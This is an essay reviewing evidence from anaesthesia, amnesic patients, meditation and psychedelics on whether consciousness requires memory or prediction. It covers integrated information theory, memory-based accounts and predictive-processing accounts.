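# Whether consciousness persists under anaesthetics and psychedelics when memory and prediction are impaired

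## What the question asks

Anaesthetics and psychedelics change consciousness, and many of them also impair memory, anticipation or thinking about the future. These effects bear on the old question of whether a creature can have experiences while remembering nothing and expecting nothing. If people on these drugs still have experiences after losing memory and prediction, the answer is yes. But a drug can block one kind of memory and leave another intact, and a person who remembers nothing afterwards may have had no experience to remember.

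For a major operation, anaesthetists commonly give separate drugs: one for oblivion, one for pain, and a muscle relaxant that paralyses the body so that the surgeon can work. In the isolated forearm technique, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm before giving the relaxant, so the drug never reaches that hand. Researchers at the University of Auckland give "if you can hear me, squeeze my hand" as a typical command, and some patients do squeeze. A few hours later, such a patient may remember nothing of the operation and feel sure of having slept through it. *Consciousness and Anesthesia* (Alkire, Hudetz and Tononi, 2008) describes patients who carried on a conversation by hand signals during surgery and afterwards denied ever being awake.

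The patient heard a sentence, understood it and moved a hand. Whether she felt anything at the time is a separate question from what her mind had lost, and both questions depend on words that people use loosely.

### Consciousness, connectedness and responsiveness

Consciousness here means having any experience at all, including a dream or a vague feeling of floating. A person can be conscious without being awake, able to move or able to remember the experience later. Connectedness is narrower and means experiencing the surroundings, such as the surgeon's voice or the pull of an instrument. Responsiveness is behaviour in reaction to a command or a touch. Chauhan and Khan (2026) separate the three in this way in *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, and *Mechanisms Underlying Disorders of Consciousness* uses the same division in research on coma and related conditions.

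Since the 1840s, anaesthetists have in practice counted patients as unconscious when they stop moving to command. Alkire and colleagues grant that this test is convenient but list cases where it fails. Dreamers have vivid experiences but do not respond. A surgical patient whose anaesthetic runs low while the muscle relaxant still works feels the operation but cannot move. Low doses of ketamine can take away the motivation to follow commands. They also cite a woman with large frontal brain lesions who did not respond at the bedside, but whose cortex showed the same activation patterns as a healthy person's when researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis. The result also depends on the stimulus, since people stop responding to clicks before they stop responding to speech as a propofol infusion deepens, according to Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption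 of Conscious-State Organization*.

Bonhomme, Staquet and colleagues (2019), in *General Anesthesia*, distinguish three states. In unconsciousness the person has no experience, though an arm may still jerk away from a painful stimulus by reflex. In disconnected consciousness the person has experiences generated from within but does not perceive the surroundings. In connected consciousness the person perceives the surroundings as well. On their account, deliberate recall is possible after either conscious state, though probably rare after connected episodes. Implicit memory, which affects later behaviour without any feeling of remembering, is possible after all three states. So neither a lack of memories nor an implicit memory shows which state the patient was in.

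### Kinds of memory

To obey the instruction "squeeze twice if you are in pain", a patient has to hold it in working memory for a second or two. She also needs semantic memory, which is general knowledge about words and the world, to know what squeezing and pain are. To describe the experience the next morning, she needs episodic memory, the long-term memory of particular events.

Anaesthetics impair different abilities at different doses. In *Psychology in the operating theatre*, Wang, Deeprose and colleagues (2013) conclude from studies of low doses that the ability to form long-term memories is impaired before language and working memory are. Alkire and colleagues place the loss of working memory at much higher doses, near the point where people stop responding, and suggest that some patients fail to obey a command because they immediately forget it. At a wide range of doses between these,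 a person can talk and follow instructions but will remember none of it. Midazolam, a sedative that doctors often give for endoscopy, regularly has this effect. Many patients believe afterwards that they were unconscious, although staff clearly saw that they were not.

Episodic memory has three stages. Encoding lays a memory down as the event happens, consolidation stabilises it over the following minutes and hours, and retrieval brings it back. A failure at any stage can leave a patient unable to recall the event, but a patient whose consolidation failed may have had an intact memory for some minutes, and one whose retrieval failed may still have it. Anaesthetists see signs of retrieval failure. Wang and colleagues note that recollections of surgery are often fragile and surface only when more vivid memories of the hospital visit have faded, which is why the better studies interview patients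 several times. Anterograde amnesia, the usual name for what these drugs cause, means only that new lasting memories fail to form while older ones survive.

Retrieval can also succeed in part. Recollection brings back details of where and when something happened, while familiarity is only the feeling of having met it before. *Ayahuasca enhances the formation of hippocampal-dependent episodic memory* summarises experiments in which people took a drug and then studied material for a later test. Ketamine and sedatives such as alcohol weakened both recollection and familiarity. Psilocybin weakened recollection, but familiarity tended to improve. Whether psilocybin impairs memory therefore depends on which of the two is measured.

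Pooling different memory tests does not show clearly whether psychedelics impair memory. *Cognitive functioning associated with acute and subacute effects of classic psychedelics* pooled 16 studies with 368 participants and found no significant memory impairment under psychedelics, but the confidence interval ran from a large impairment to a slight gain. The tests included repeating strings of digits (working memory), learning word lists (episodic memory) and remembering to carry out an intention. Almost 90 percent of the variation was between results within the same studies, roughly as expected if the tests measured different things.

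### Kinds of prediction

"Prediction" covers at least as much ground, and writers on consciousness slide between its senses more often than they do with memory.

Sensory prediction is automatic. When a person hears the same tone repeatedly, the brain comes to expect it, and a different tone produces a larger electrical response. Researchers call the gap between expected and actual input a prediction error, and they often measure it by the extra response, called the mismatch negativity. This all happens within fractions of a second and needs no attention, so it occurs even while the person is reading a book.

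Anticipation over seconds is different. It usually enters experience as a sense of what is about to happen, and it guides action. For example, a listener waits for the end of a sentence, a driver who sees brake lights starts to slow down, and a patient who has felt one incision braces for another.

Future thinking is imagining or planning one's own future, from this evening's dinner to retirement. Psychologists group it with recalling one's own past as "mental time travel", because both involve picturing oneself at another time. Some theorists use "temporal depth" for how far the brain's model of the world reaches into the past and future. Future thinking has greater temporal depth than sensory prediction.

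Much of the dispute over consciousness, memory and prediction depends on which kind of memory or prediction a writer means. One philosopher might cite the patient who squeezes a hand on command during an operation as proof of consciousness without memory, and another might reply that no experience could last even a moment unless the brain retained what had just happened. They need not disagree, because the patient has no episodic memory of the operation but must keep the command in mind long enough to obey it. Similarly, a person at the height of a psychedelic experience might have no thought of next week, or no notion that there will be one, and still hear a wrong note as wrong. That would count against a theory that consciousness requires a self that extends into the future, but not against a theory that experience consists of the brain's moment-to-moment predictions of its input.

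### The drugs

Most of the evidence comes from nine drugs. Propofol and midazolam strengthen the action of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. Xenon and ketamine block the NMDA receptor, one of the receptors for the excitatory transmitter glutamate. Ketamine is a dissociative, one of the NMDA blockers that cut people off from their body and surroundings. Psilocybin, LSD and DMT are classic psychedelics, which act mainly through the serotonin 2A receptor. The ketamine doses below are single intravenous doses per kilogram of body weight, and follow Chauhan and Khan, and Alnagger, Cardone and colleagues in *Neurophysiological Markers of (Dis)Connectedness*.

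| Drug | Main receptor target | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Propofol | GABA(A), strengthened | Sedation and amnesia, then unresponsiveness |
| Midazolam | GABA(A), strengthened | Calm and drowsiness with marked amnesia, often while the patient can still talk |
| Dexmedetomidine | Alpha-2 adrenergic, activated | A sleep-like state from which a voice or gentle touch can wake the person |
| Xenon | NMDA, blocked | Unresponsiveness, usually with little or no experience to report afterwards |
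| Ketamine, under 0.15 mg | NMDA, blocked | Reduced sensitivity to pain, no obvious mental effect |
| Ketamine, about 0.3–0.5 mg | As above | Pain relief; poorer alertness, memory and logical thinking |
| Ketamine, about 0.5–1 mg | As above | Detachment from body, surroundings and self |
| Ketamine, about 1–2 mg | As above | Unresponsiveness, often with amnesia and with vivid dreams on later report |
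| Psilocybin | Serotonin 2A, activated | Several hours of altered perception, thought and sense of self |
| LSD | Serotonin 2A, activated | Similar to psilocybin and longer, often eight hours or more |
| DMT | Serotonin 2A, activated | When smoked or injected, minutes of immersive visions |
| 5-MeO-DMT | Serotonin 1A and 2A, activated | A short, overwhelming state, often with ego dissolution (loss of the sense of self) and little imagery |

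The ketamine steps are approximate. Chauhan and Khan stress that the ranges overlap, that people differ, and that a rapid injection and a slow infusion of the same total amount can produce different states. The figures also apply to the ordinary mixture of ketamine's two mirror-image forms, one of which, S-ketamine, has the same effect at about half the dose. Alnagger and colleagues add that once a person has stopped responding, more ketamine does not seem to deepen the sedation, unlike propofol.

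We can't infer much about the state a drug produces from the receptor it acts on. Xenon and ketamine share a target, yet xenon slows the brain's electrical rhythms much as conventional anaesthetics do, while ketamine speeds them up. Subtypes of a single receptor can also have different effects. Kordas reports that amnesia depends on a subtype of the GABA(A) receptor in the hippocampus, a region essential for episodic memory, and that experimenters can separate this effect from sedation.

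Comparisons between anaesthesia and sleep are common but only roughly right. *Quantifying arousal and awareness in altered states of consciousness* likens propofol and xenon to dreamless sleep, and ketamine to the rapid-eye-movement sleep that goes with vivid dreams. The comparison seems too simple for propofol. In the imaging study *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, 39 healthy men received either propofol or dexmedetomidine until they no longer responded. The experimenters then woke and immediately interviewed them, and most described internally generated experiences.

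### What a demonstration would need

A single well-documented moment of experience without a capacity such as working memory would refute the claim that experience needs that capacity. If experience and the capacity fade together as the dose rises, that is much weaker evidence that experience needs the capacity, because a drug that acts throughout the brain can impair two independent things at once.

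Such a moment counts only if the person had an experience while the function in question was absent, not merely weaker.

Establishing that experience occurred is difficult. Interviews after an operation cannot detect awareness in a patient with amnesia, which Russell (1989) notes is true by definition in *Conscious awareness during general anaesthesia*. Squeezing a hand on command during surgery is better evidence, but it is still behaviour. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* points out that patients in these studies answer commands with the free hand but do not use it unprompted to alert anyone, as a frightened and fully awake person presumably would. Brain recordings do not easily solve the problem. According to the review *Are we really unconscious in "unconscious" states?*, some of the indices that clinicians use have failed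 to detect that people could answer commands, even when those people had received a muscle relaxant and no anaesthetic.

How often people report experiences depends heavily on how and when someone asks them. Sikka, Hu and Heifets (2026) collected 157 studies in *Dreaming during anaesthesia*. In experiments on volunteers, the share who recalled dreams after propofol ranged from 0 to 77 percent, while large clinical trials of anaesthesia typically found 3 to 8 percent. The three researchers attribute this gap mainly to method, and recall was higher when interviewers questioned people as soon as they woke.

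The condition on timing rules out a lot of evidence that looks relevant. A drug's concentration in the brain changes by the minute, and an interview on the ward measures what a person can retrieve hours later, not what the brain was retaining when the anaesthetist spoke. Volunteers on psychedelics can take memory tests at moderate doses, but the most striking reports, of time stopping or the self vanishing, come from doses at which nobody could follow the instructions. Inferring a total loss of memory at those doses from an impairment at moderate ones is therefore a guess.

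Failure on one test is weak evidence that memory or prediction is absent, since a more sensitive test may detect what remains. Wang and colleagues describe a study in which Deeprose and Andrade played words to patients during surgery under propofol. The patients had received no muscle relaxant, so they could have moved if they had woken, but none did. After recovery they were still more likely to complete word beginnings with the words they had heard, so some memory of those words had formed. The same problem affects tests of sensory prediction. Bonhomme and colleagues list studies in which propofol suppressed the late part of the brain's response to an unexpected sound and altered the early part in higher cortical areas, outside the auditory cortex. An experimenter who recorded only the late part could conclude that prediction had stopped when some of the processes behind it were still active.

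## The view that consciousness needs neither lasting memory nor foresight

Some neuroscientists hold that consciousness does not need lasting memory, and their best evidence comes from brain injury. Koch and Tononi (2008) write in *Can Machines Be Conscious?* that "being conscious does not require either explicit or working memory". Explicit memory, which includes episodic memory, is whatever a person can deliberately recall. They were writing for an engineering magazine about whether a computer could ever have experiences, and they thought a conscious machine could also do without emotion, attention, self-reflection and language, and without sensing the world or acting in it.

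All of their evidence is about humans and animals. They apply it to machines by assuming that if an evolved organism can be conscious without something, so can a machine. A reader who rejects that assumption can still accept the list as a claim about people, which is what matters for anaesthetics and psychedelics. The evidence varies considerably from item to item.

| Ability | Evidence that Koch and Tononi give | Was it completely absent? |
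|---|---|---|
| Sensing and acting | Dreamers notice almost nothing around them and can barely move; patients with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed | Nearly |
| Emotion | Some people with frontal brain damage seem indifferent to everything, yet see and hear much as before | Unclear, since they may feel more than they show |
| Attention | People absorbed in a film stay aware of some of their surroundings | Unclear, since a little attention may remain |
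| Self-reflection | A motorcyclist swerving through traffic is vividly conscious without reflecting on it | Possibly, for a moment |
| Language | Some patients lose the use of words; mice never had it | Yes, though some people doubt that mice are conscious |
| Explicit memory | The patient H.M. could form no new long-term memories | Yes, for new memories |
| Working memory | No case | – |

The list does not include foresight. The nearest thing is a remark that people with widespread damage to the front of the brain have serious trouble planning, while their perception seems almost intact.

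Koch and Tononi replace all these abilities with a single requirement, which they call integrated information. A light sensor that can only be on or off distinguishes two states, or one bit. A camera with a million such sensors can record 2^1,000,000 different patterns, but each sensor works independently, so the camera is no more a single system than a million separate sensors would be. A conscious brain also has a huge range of possible states, but it cannot be divided into independent parts without damage. Koch and Tononi measure integrated information by a number, Φ, which they take to set the level of consciousness. Memory is not part of this definition. Seeing darkness is informative because the brain could have been in countless other states, and the person does not have to recall any of them.

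### The argument in steps

Without the theory, the argument about memory has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In state S, a person is having an experience.
2. In state S, that person lacks function F.
3. So having an experience does not require F.

One sound case is enough, because "experience requires F" allows no exceptions. Further cases would only make us more confident in the premises.

The second premise requires that people lack memory, but most drug studies of memory find only that people do worse on a test after taking the drug than after taking a placebo. Someone who thinks that experience needs memory can reply that it needs only a little.

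Finding a process without consciousness also does not show that consciousness can occur without that process. Koch and Tononi support the claim that consciousness does not require attention with an experiment that instead shows attention without consciousness. People looked at pictures of nudes with one eye while coloured squares flashed in front of the other. The flashing made the nudes invisible, so the viewers could not even say where they were, yet they still registered a nude of the opposite sex. This shows that attention is not enough for experience, but not whether experience can occur without attention. Drug research can make the same mistake. If a sleeping or anaesthetised brain still predicts the next tone while the person experiences nothing, then sensory prediction is not sufficient for consciousness, but it could still be necessary.

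Koch and Tononi show at best that consciousness can survive the loss of one function at a time, since their conscious people without language, without new memories and without movement are different people. Similarly, an aeroplane with four engines can fly after losing any one of them, but not after losing all four. In *Only integrate* (2008), a reply on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, the writer finds it hard to grasp what would be left after removing everything on the list, beyond "a sort of contentless core of subjectivity". That difficulty does not refute Koch and Tononi, but their cases don't establish that such a core could exist on its own.

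The argument is also limited in what it shows about development. Koch and Tononi say that consciousness does not require interaction with the environment, but add that whether a child needs such interaction to become conscious is a separate question. The same caution applies to memory, since an adult who loses it may go on having experiences only because it helped to shape his brain in childhood. This matters little for the drug cases, where the question is whether experience continues in people who grew up with normal memories.

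### Amnesia without drugs

Three patients with severe amnesia show how much memory and foresight a conscious person can lose. In 1953 surgeons removed most of H.M.'s hippocampus on both sides, along with neighbouring tissue, to treat his epilepsy. He could still recall events from before the operation, but he formed no lasting memories of his nurses or his hospital room. K.C., a Canadian who injured his brain in a motorcycle accident in 1981, could not recall any episode from his own life or imagine his future. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, K.C. did not know and described his mind as blank. He still knew many facts about the world, and he could play chess and hold a conversation. Clive Wearing, a British musician, lost his memory to a brain infection in 1985 and forgets new events within moments. He could still play the piano, conduct a choir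 and recognise his wife. For years he wrote in a diary that he had just woken up for the first time, and he crossed out the earlier entries, insisting that he had not been conscious when he wrote them.

Nobody who met these men doubted that they were conscious, so the first premise is about as safe as a claim about someone else's consciousness can be. The second is safe for the functions that each man had really lost. H.M.'s case shows that experience does not require forming new episodic memories, and K.C.'s shows that it does not require remembering one's past or imagining one's future. K.C. is the best evidence that consciousness does not need foresight, although he kept some abilities that concern the future. Researchers later found that he chose between smaller immediate rewards and larger later ones much as healthy people do. He also followed conversations and chess games, which requires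 some anticipation of what comes next.

Wearing's crossed-out entries resemble the denials of the surgical patients who had conversed by hand signals. In both cases a person confidently denies an earlier experience, but the denial is weak evidence that the experience didn't occur. Alkire and colleagues conclude from the surgical patients that "retrospective oblivion is no proof of unconsciousness". One hypothesis is that light anaesthesia disables the deeper brain mechanisms behind such patients' spontaneous behaviour, while the cortex and thalamus go on integrating information and noradrenaline keeps the patients in touch with their surroundings.

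Anaesthetics add to the evidence from amnesia because they remove memory for an hour or so from people whose brains are otherwise healthy. They also combine experience with amnesia far more often than brain injury does. According to the University of Auckland's *ConsCIOUS2* study page, 4.6 percent of patients in an earlier study responded to commands under general anaesthesia, but only one or two in 1,000 later recall having been aware.

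People who hold this view accept that experience can leave no memory, so they can no longer treat a blank report as evidence that there was no experience. Koch and Tononi write that consciousness fades at the beginning of deep sleep. The philosophical chapter *Why have neuroscientists thought that consciousness disappears during dreamless sleep?* explains that one reason for believing this is that people woken from deep sleep report fragments of thought or remember nothing. They might have been conscious and forgotten it. Alkire and colleagues, including Tononi, have evidence that does not depend on recall. A magnetic pulse to the cortex of a waking person sets off activity that moves through a series of brain areas for about 300 milliseconds, but early in non-dreaming sleep the response stays local and ends within 150. This shows that the sleeping brain is less integrated, but to conclude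 that experience is absent, one must already accept that consciousness depends on integration.

### Experience with almost no content

H.M. and K.C. each lacked a few functions, but certain meditators may come closer to lacking most of them at once. In *Minimal phenomenal experience*, the philosopher Metzinger (2020) collects reports of "pure consciousness", in which meditators describe being wide awake without thoughts, perceptions or any sense of time. In one account from 1986, a meditator alone in his room heard a knock at the door and realised that for some time before it he had been awake but aware of nothing in particular. Metzinger proposes that such states are the simplest form of experience and that they lack a self, a representation of time and a location in space, all of which others have thought essential. He suggests that low doses of general anaesthetics may also produce them.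 Philosophers such as Chris Letheby and Raphaël Millière have asked similar questions about psychedelic states that lack a sense of self.

If the reports are accurate, these people had experiences without any foresight they could notice, since a person with no sense of time is not picturing tomorrow or waiting for the next moment. Metzinger suggests that during the deepest episodes the processes that form autobiographical memory are also suspended, so that only entering and leaving the state become part of the person's life story.

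But then it is hard to see how anyone could describe the episode afterwards. Metzinger answers partly that people can retain something of an experience they cannot report, as research on amnesia and trauma suggests. Sceptics suspect that meditators construct the description later. The man who heard the knock might have remembered a stretch of empty awareness, or he might have noticed a gap and concluded that he had been awake during it.

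The largest survey of these states does not help much with this problem. In *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, Gamma and Metzinger (2021) analysed answers from 1,403 people, mostly regular meditators, to 92 questions about one experience of pure awareness. They asked participants to choose an experience in which the quality of pure awareness stood out, or one that they remembered particularly clearly. This is a sensible way to get a good description, but it selects experiences that left a strong memory, so the survey can't show whether experience occurs while memory is failing. Gamma and Metzinger also define full absorption by what a person can later remember and report.

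The survey is more useful on time. Questions about the passage and duration of time fell into one statistical group with questions about effort and desire. The question about a sense of "now" fell into another, with alertness and a sense of "here". Questions about spontaneous memories and planning for the future were in a third, with thoughts and emotions. So the sense of time flowing seems to vary separately from the sense of the present, and a person who reports losing the first may still have the second. These groupings are rough. The twelve that Gamma and Metzinger chose account for 44 percent of the variation in the answers, and only about half of the participants gave answers to two almost identical questions that differed by no more than 10 points on a 100-point scale.

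Metzinger's hypothesis is that the brain keeps predicting in these states, and that pure awareness is itself the content of a predictive model in which the brain represents its own alertness. *The emergence of subjective temporality* (Bellingrath, 2024) takes the same view and supports it with a computer simulation. In Bellingrath's theory, the brain constantly predicts its input, and the felt width of the present moment comes from the way the brain models itself. The changes in time experience that people report in deep meditation emerge in the simulation while it continues to make predictions. Metzinger's cases therefore count against the idea that a conscious person must be aware of a future, but he would not use them against the idea that the brain's predictions produce consciousness.

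He also does not offer them as proof that consciousness can exist without a self, time and space. On the University of Mainz's *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience Project* page, his group calls this a background assumption of the research. He treats "consciousness" as a concept without sharp boundaries, which some states fit better than others, and doubts that it has a set of necessary conditions. If he is right, the question whether F is necessary may have no clear answer in borderline cases, such as nearly empty experiences.

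### Working memory

The weakest step in the view is from the claim that consciousness doesn't need lasting memory to the claim that it doesn't need memory at all. H.M. could not remember his doctors from one day to the next, but he could understand a question and answer it, so he must have held its beginning in mind until he reached its end. K.C. also still had working memory, as does a surgical patient who squeezes twice to signal pain. A critic can say that these patients' experience needed working memory and no other kind.

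Koch and Tononi also claim that working memory is unnecessary for consciousness, but they don't describe anyone who had lost it. A person gazing at a sunset may not be using working memory, but she still has it, so the second premise fails.

Some anaesthetics might provide the missing case of experience without working memory, since they block working memory near the dose at which people stop responding. If experience outlasts working memory as the dose rises, there should be a narrow range of doses in which a person feels something but cannot hold on to any of it. She would forget any command at once, so to an observer she would look just like a patient who never heard it. As Kordas points out, a patient's failure to respond does not show at which stage the processing of the command broke down.

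Waking her and asking at once would not settle it either. If she described a dream, her memory would not have failed completely, since she kept some of the dream until she was asked. If she described nothing, she might have forgotten an experience or not had one.

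## The view that consciousness depends on memory or prediction

Koch and Tononi could not point to anyone who had experiences but no working memory. Some researchers think no such person could exist, because they consider experience a kind of remembering. Others think experience comes from the brain's predictions about its input or about the results of its own actions. Both groups can accept that H.M. and K.C. were conscious, depending on which kind of memory or prediction they think is necessary and how far back or ahead it has to reach.

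### Experience as remembering

The main memory theory starts from evidence that experience lags behind events. In 1979 Benjamin Libet and colleagues stimulated the part of the cortex that handles touch, and people felt a tingle only if the stimulation lasted about 500 milliseconds. Budson, Richman and Kensinger (2022), in *Consciousness as a Memory System*, point out that a half-second delay is too long for decisions in sport. A professional baseball player has about 125 milliseconds after the ball leaves the pitcher's hand to decide whether to swing.

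Later events can also change how people experience earlier ones, which psychologists call a postdictive effect. In the "cutaneous rabbit" illusion, an experimenter taps someone's arm five times at the wrist, three times near the elbow and twice near the shoulder. The person feels something hopping up the arm. Some of the wrist taps seem to land partway to the elbow, although they came before any tap near the elbow. Similarly, when a red disc appears for 40 milliseconds and a green one replaces it for another 40, people see a single yellow disc.

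Budson and colleagues conclude that we never experience events directly. In their view, unconscious processes perceive, decide and act, and experience is a memory of what they have already done. Remembering always places an event at an earlier time, so a touch seems to happen when it did rather than half a second later. In the cutaneous rabbit illusion, the delay also gives the brain time to fill in the hops before the person feels any of them.

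Episodic memory is a poor record of the past, but it lets people recombine remembered events. Someone who remembers finding berries near a cave, and remembers a bear chasing her there on another day, can imagine what might happen on the next visit. Budson and colleagues also think that consciousness evolved as part of this ability, and that abstract reasoning and language came later.

Budson and colleagues treat working, episodic and semantic memory as one "conscious memory system", in which any part that still works can support some experience. The theory therefore doesn't make episodic memory necessary for consciousness, so it isn't refuted by the case of H.M., who was conscious but could form no new episodic memories. In *Memory, Sleep, Dreams, and Consciousness*, Budson and Paller argue that the working memory and older memories that a patient like H.M. keeps are enough for him to perceive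 the present normally, though he loses one aspect of consciousness. For example, according to Budson and colleagues, such patients typically miss subtle differences between visual scenes and are worse at imagining the future.

Budson and Paller put the delay between an event and the experience of it at 350 to 500 milliseconds. Sensory memory, the brief trace an input leaves, lasts roughly half a second to two seconds. The input has to last long enough for working memory to pick it up, but it doesn't have to be remembered the next day. Dreams need no lasting storage either. Budson and Paller describe a dream as a storyline that the brain assembles from fragments of old memories within the narrow limits of working memory. In one diary study, more than 80 percent of dreams contained features of the dreamer's life, but less than 1 percent replayed a particular event with the feeling of being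 back there. Their account is therefore compatible with a patient dreaming under propofol and forgetting the dream.

In *Memory and Consciousness*, Madan (2023) uses animal research to argue that consciousness can occur without episodic memory, and that animals can use episodic memory without consciously retrieving it. The first point is a weak objection to the theory if working memory alone is enough for experience. The second is a stronger objection, because Budson and colleagues hold that explicit memory cannot operate unconsciously.

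A simpler worry is that a delay does not amount to memory, just as a half-second delay does not make a live broadcast a recording. But the illusions show that the brain collects input over some hundreds of milliseconds before it settles what the person experiences, so something must hold that input. Whether to call this "memory" is partly a choice of words. Budson and colleagues say only that their explanation is more economical than others, not that the others are wrong.

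They also suggest how drugs could test the theory. If a drug that impairs explicit memory, such as a benzodiazepine, also impairs consciousness, and a drug that impairs consciousness also impairs memory, the two probably share a system. Patients who chat under the benzodiazepine midazolam and later forget the conversation don't refute the theory, because they still have working memory. Only a drug that removed working memory as well, while experience persisted, would refute it.

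Whether a study of anaesthetised patients could refute the memory theory depends on how one defines working memory. In an experiment by Trübutschek and colleagues, people guessed the location of a target they said they had not seen, and did better than chance even after a delay. Budson and colleagues accept the result but doubt that it counts as unconscious working memory, since they regard working memory as conscious by definition. By the same reasoning, they could take any sign of experience in an anaesthetised patient as proof that some working memory remained. To make the theory testable, an experimenter would have to measure working memory separately, for example by asking the patient to squeeze once for each of the last two words she heard.

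Delirious patients run about, undress and drink, and afterwards remember none of it. Budson and colleagues suggest that these patients form no memories because they act without awareness. But the surgical patients who conversed by hand signals also remembered nothing, so the amnesia does not show that delirious patients lack awareness.

In 2022 Budson and colleagues argued that every region of the cortex can support its own kind of experience and that none is critical. Boston University's *Researchers Explain the Neural Mechanisms that Enable Conscious Experience* (2026) describes a newer version of the theory, which Budson developed with the neuroscientist Hinze Hogendoorn and the psychologist Donna Rose Addis. In this version, the same circuits produce memories of the past, perception of the present and imagined futures, and three large networks are critical for consciousness because they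 are critical for memory and simulation. This change matters for drug research because the claim about the networks is easier to refute. A drug might disrupt them while vivid experience continues.

### Edelman's remembered present

In *The Remembered Present* (1989), Gerald Edelman proposed that consciousness arises when signals pass rapidly back and forth between two sets of areas in the cortex, a process he called re-entry. One set sorts current input into categories such as shapes, sounds and movements. The other holds value-category memory, a store of links between such categories and past reward, pain or need. He thought re-entry let past learning bind the current input into a single scene.

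One of his examples is an animal in the jungle at dusk that notices a shift in the wind and a change in the sounds around it. Each has happened before without consequence, but the last time they happened together, a jaguar appeared, so the animal flees. It does not need to recall that earlier evening or think of it as past, because what it learned then is part of how the present scene looks and sounds to it.

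Edelman called this primary consciousness and thought that many animals have it. Humans also have higher-order consciousness, which adds a self with a past and a future and depends on the ability to use symbols. K.C. kept primary consciousness but lost much of his higher-order consciousness.

The scene in Edelman's theory lasts from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, but it depends on memory built over years. Anaesthetics don't erase years of learning, so a drug that only stops new memories from forming doesn't contradict the theory. To contradict it, a drug would have to stop the exchange between perception and memory while experience continued. Metzinger's meditators may be a harder case for Edelman than any amnesic patient, because a state with no thoughts or perceptions contains no scene to bind. Tononi, who worked closely with Edelman in the 1990s, later kept the idea of integration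 but dropped the memory requirement.

### How a predictive brain works

Predictive theories of the brain share a cycle with four steps:

1. The brain has a model of what is causing its sensory input, and from this it derives an expectation of the next input.
2. The input arrives, and the brain compares it with the expectation.
3. The resulting prediction error changes the model. A reliable input changes it a lot and an unreliable one changes it only a little.
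4. The revised model produces the next expectation.

Reliability has an exact meaning here. A signal that fluctuates a lot has a high variance, and its precision is 1 divided by the variance. If both the expectation and the input follow bell-shaped curves, the best possible revision is:

new estimate = expected value + w × (input − expected value)

w = precision of input ÷ (precision of input + precision of expectation)

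Suppose a man expects his bath to be 30 °C, with a precision of 1, and his hand signals 40 °C, with a precision of 4. The prediction error is 10 degrees and the weight on that error, w, is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8, so his new estimate is 38 °C. The new estimate has a precision of 5, the sum of the two, so he is more certain than before. If his fingers are numb and their signal has a precision of only 0.25, then w is 0.2 and his estimate is 32 °C, so the same water feels much cooler to him.

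The brain runs this cycle at many levels at once. Lower levels predict edges or tones over fractions of a second, while higher ones predict things that change more slowly, such as who is in the room. Many theorists identify attention with raising the precision of some signals while lowering that of others.

There is good evidence that perception works roughly like this. Deane (2021), in *Consciousness in active inference*, cites experiments in which people judged depth from two visual cues, one of which the experimenters made less reliable. Their judgements were close to the mathematical optimum. Context also affects perception, so the same blurred object may look like a hairdryer in a bathroom and a drill in a workshop.

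These experiments show how predictions shape what people experience, but they do not show that experience requires prediction. Much of the brain's prediction is unconscious, and theorists have applied the same mathematics to bacteria and plants. Critics therefore object that predictive theories do not explain which systems are conscious. *Bayesian theories of consciousness* (Rorot, 2021) reviewed the attempts to answer this objection and concluded that they share two minimal requirements, the precision and the complexity of the system's model. Neither has an agreed threshold, so an anaesthetist could not use them to tell a conscious patient from an unconscious one.

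### Perception as controlled prediction

The neuroscientist Anil Seth calls perception a "controlled hallucination". On his account, a person experiences the content of the brain's current best prediction, which sensory input constrains. When that constraint weakens, as in a dream or a hallucination, the brain keeps predicting and the person keeps having experiences, but these no longer match the surroundings. This fits disconnected consciousness well. A patient on ketamine who sees tunnels and landscapes during surgery would be experiencing predictions that sensory input barely constrains.

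Seth emphasises predictions about the body. The brain has to keep temperature, blood chemistry and heart rate within narrow limits, and it does this by anticipating changes and acting early. He argues that we experience these predictions as emotions and as the basic feeling of being a living body.

The predictions in Seth's account concern the next fraction of a second, or somewhat longer for the body, so K.C.'s inability to think about tomorrow is no counterexample. Only experience in a brain that had stopped predicting altogether would count against the account. A missing mismatch negativity could not show that a brain had stopped predicting, since it might still be predicting sounds at another level, or the state of the body. Seth and the philosopher Jakob Hohwy also present predictive processing as a framework for explaining why experiences differ, rather than as a complete theory of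 why there is any experience at all, which makes it harder to refute.

### Temporal depth

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, makes a stronger demand. His free energy principle concerns anything that keeps itself in existence. To survive, an organism has to avoid input that is very improbable for a creature of its kind, such as the signals from a body at 20 °C. The improbability of an input y is its surprise, −ln P(y). An input with a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of one in a hundred has a surprise of 4.6. An organism cannot calculate this directly, but it can minimise a related quantity, the free energy:

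F = D[Q(x), P(x|y)] − ln P(y)

Here x stands for the causes of the input, Q(x) is the organism's guess about them, and D measures how far it is from the ideal guess. D is never negative, so the free energy is never lower than the surprise. Better perception reduces D, and action can reduce the surprise by changing the input.

Bacteria do this too, so it cannot be what makes a creature conscious. In a 2018 paper, *Am I Self-Conscious?*, Friston proposed that conscious creatures differ in having "temporal thickness", or temporal depth, which means that they model the consequences of actions they have not yet taken. On his account, consciousness is inference about one's own future, and it requires self-consciousness because those consequences affect the creature itself. *Conscious active inference I* measures temporal depth by how far ahead the agent can look and how many possible courses of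 events it can consider.

The mathematics of planning extends free energy to input that has not arrived. In the version that Bellingrath uses, each possible plan π has an expected free energy:

G(π) = ambiguity + risk

A plan's ambiguity is how uncertain the input would leave the agent about the state of the world. Its risk is how far the outcomes the agent expects are from those it prefers. A thirsty woman in a dark kitchen could grope for a glass at once or switch on the light first. Groping has high ambiguity, because the object she touches might be a glass or a vase, and high risk, because she might break something. Switching on the light first lowers both, so that plan has the lower G.

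Requiring temporal depth for consciousness does not rule out K.C., who could not imagine the next day but could plan a move at chess. His temporal depth had shrunk without disappearing. Unless defenders of the requirement name a minimum depth, almost any patient who can reach for a cup will satisfy it. *The inner screen model of consciousness* (Ramstead, Albarracin and colleagues, 2023) identifies conscious processing by its role in selecting actions and counts shifts of attention as actions, so a paralysed patient could still meet that condition.

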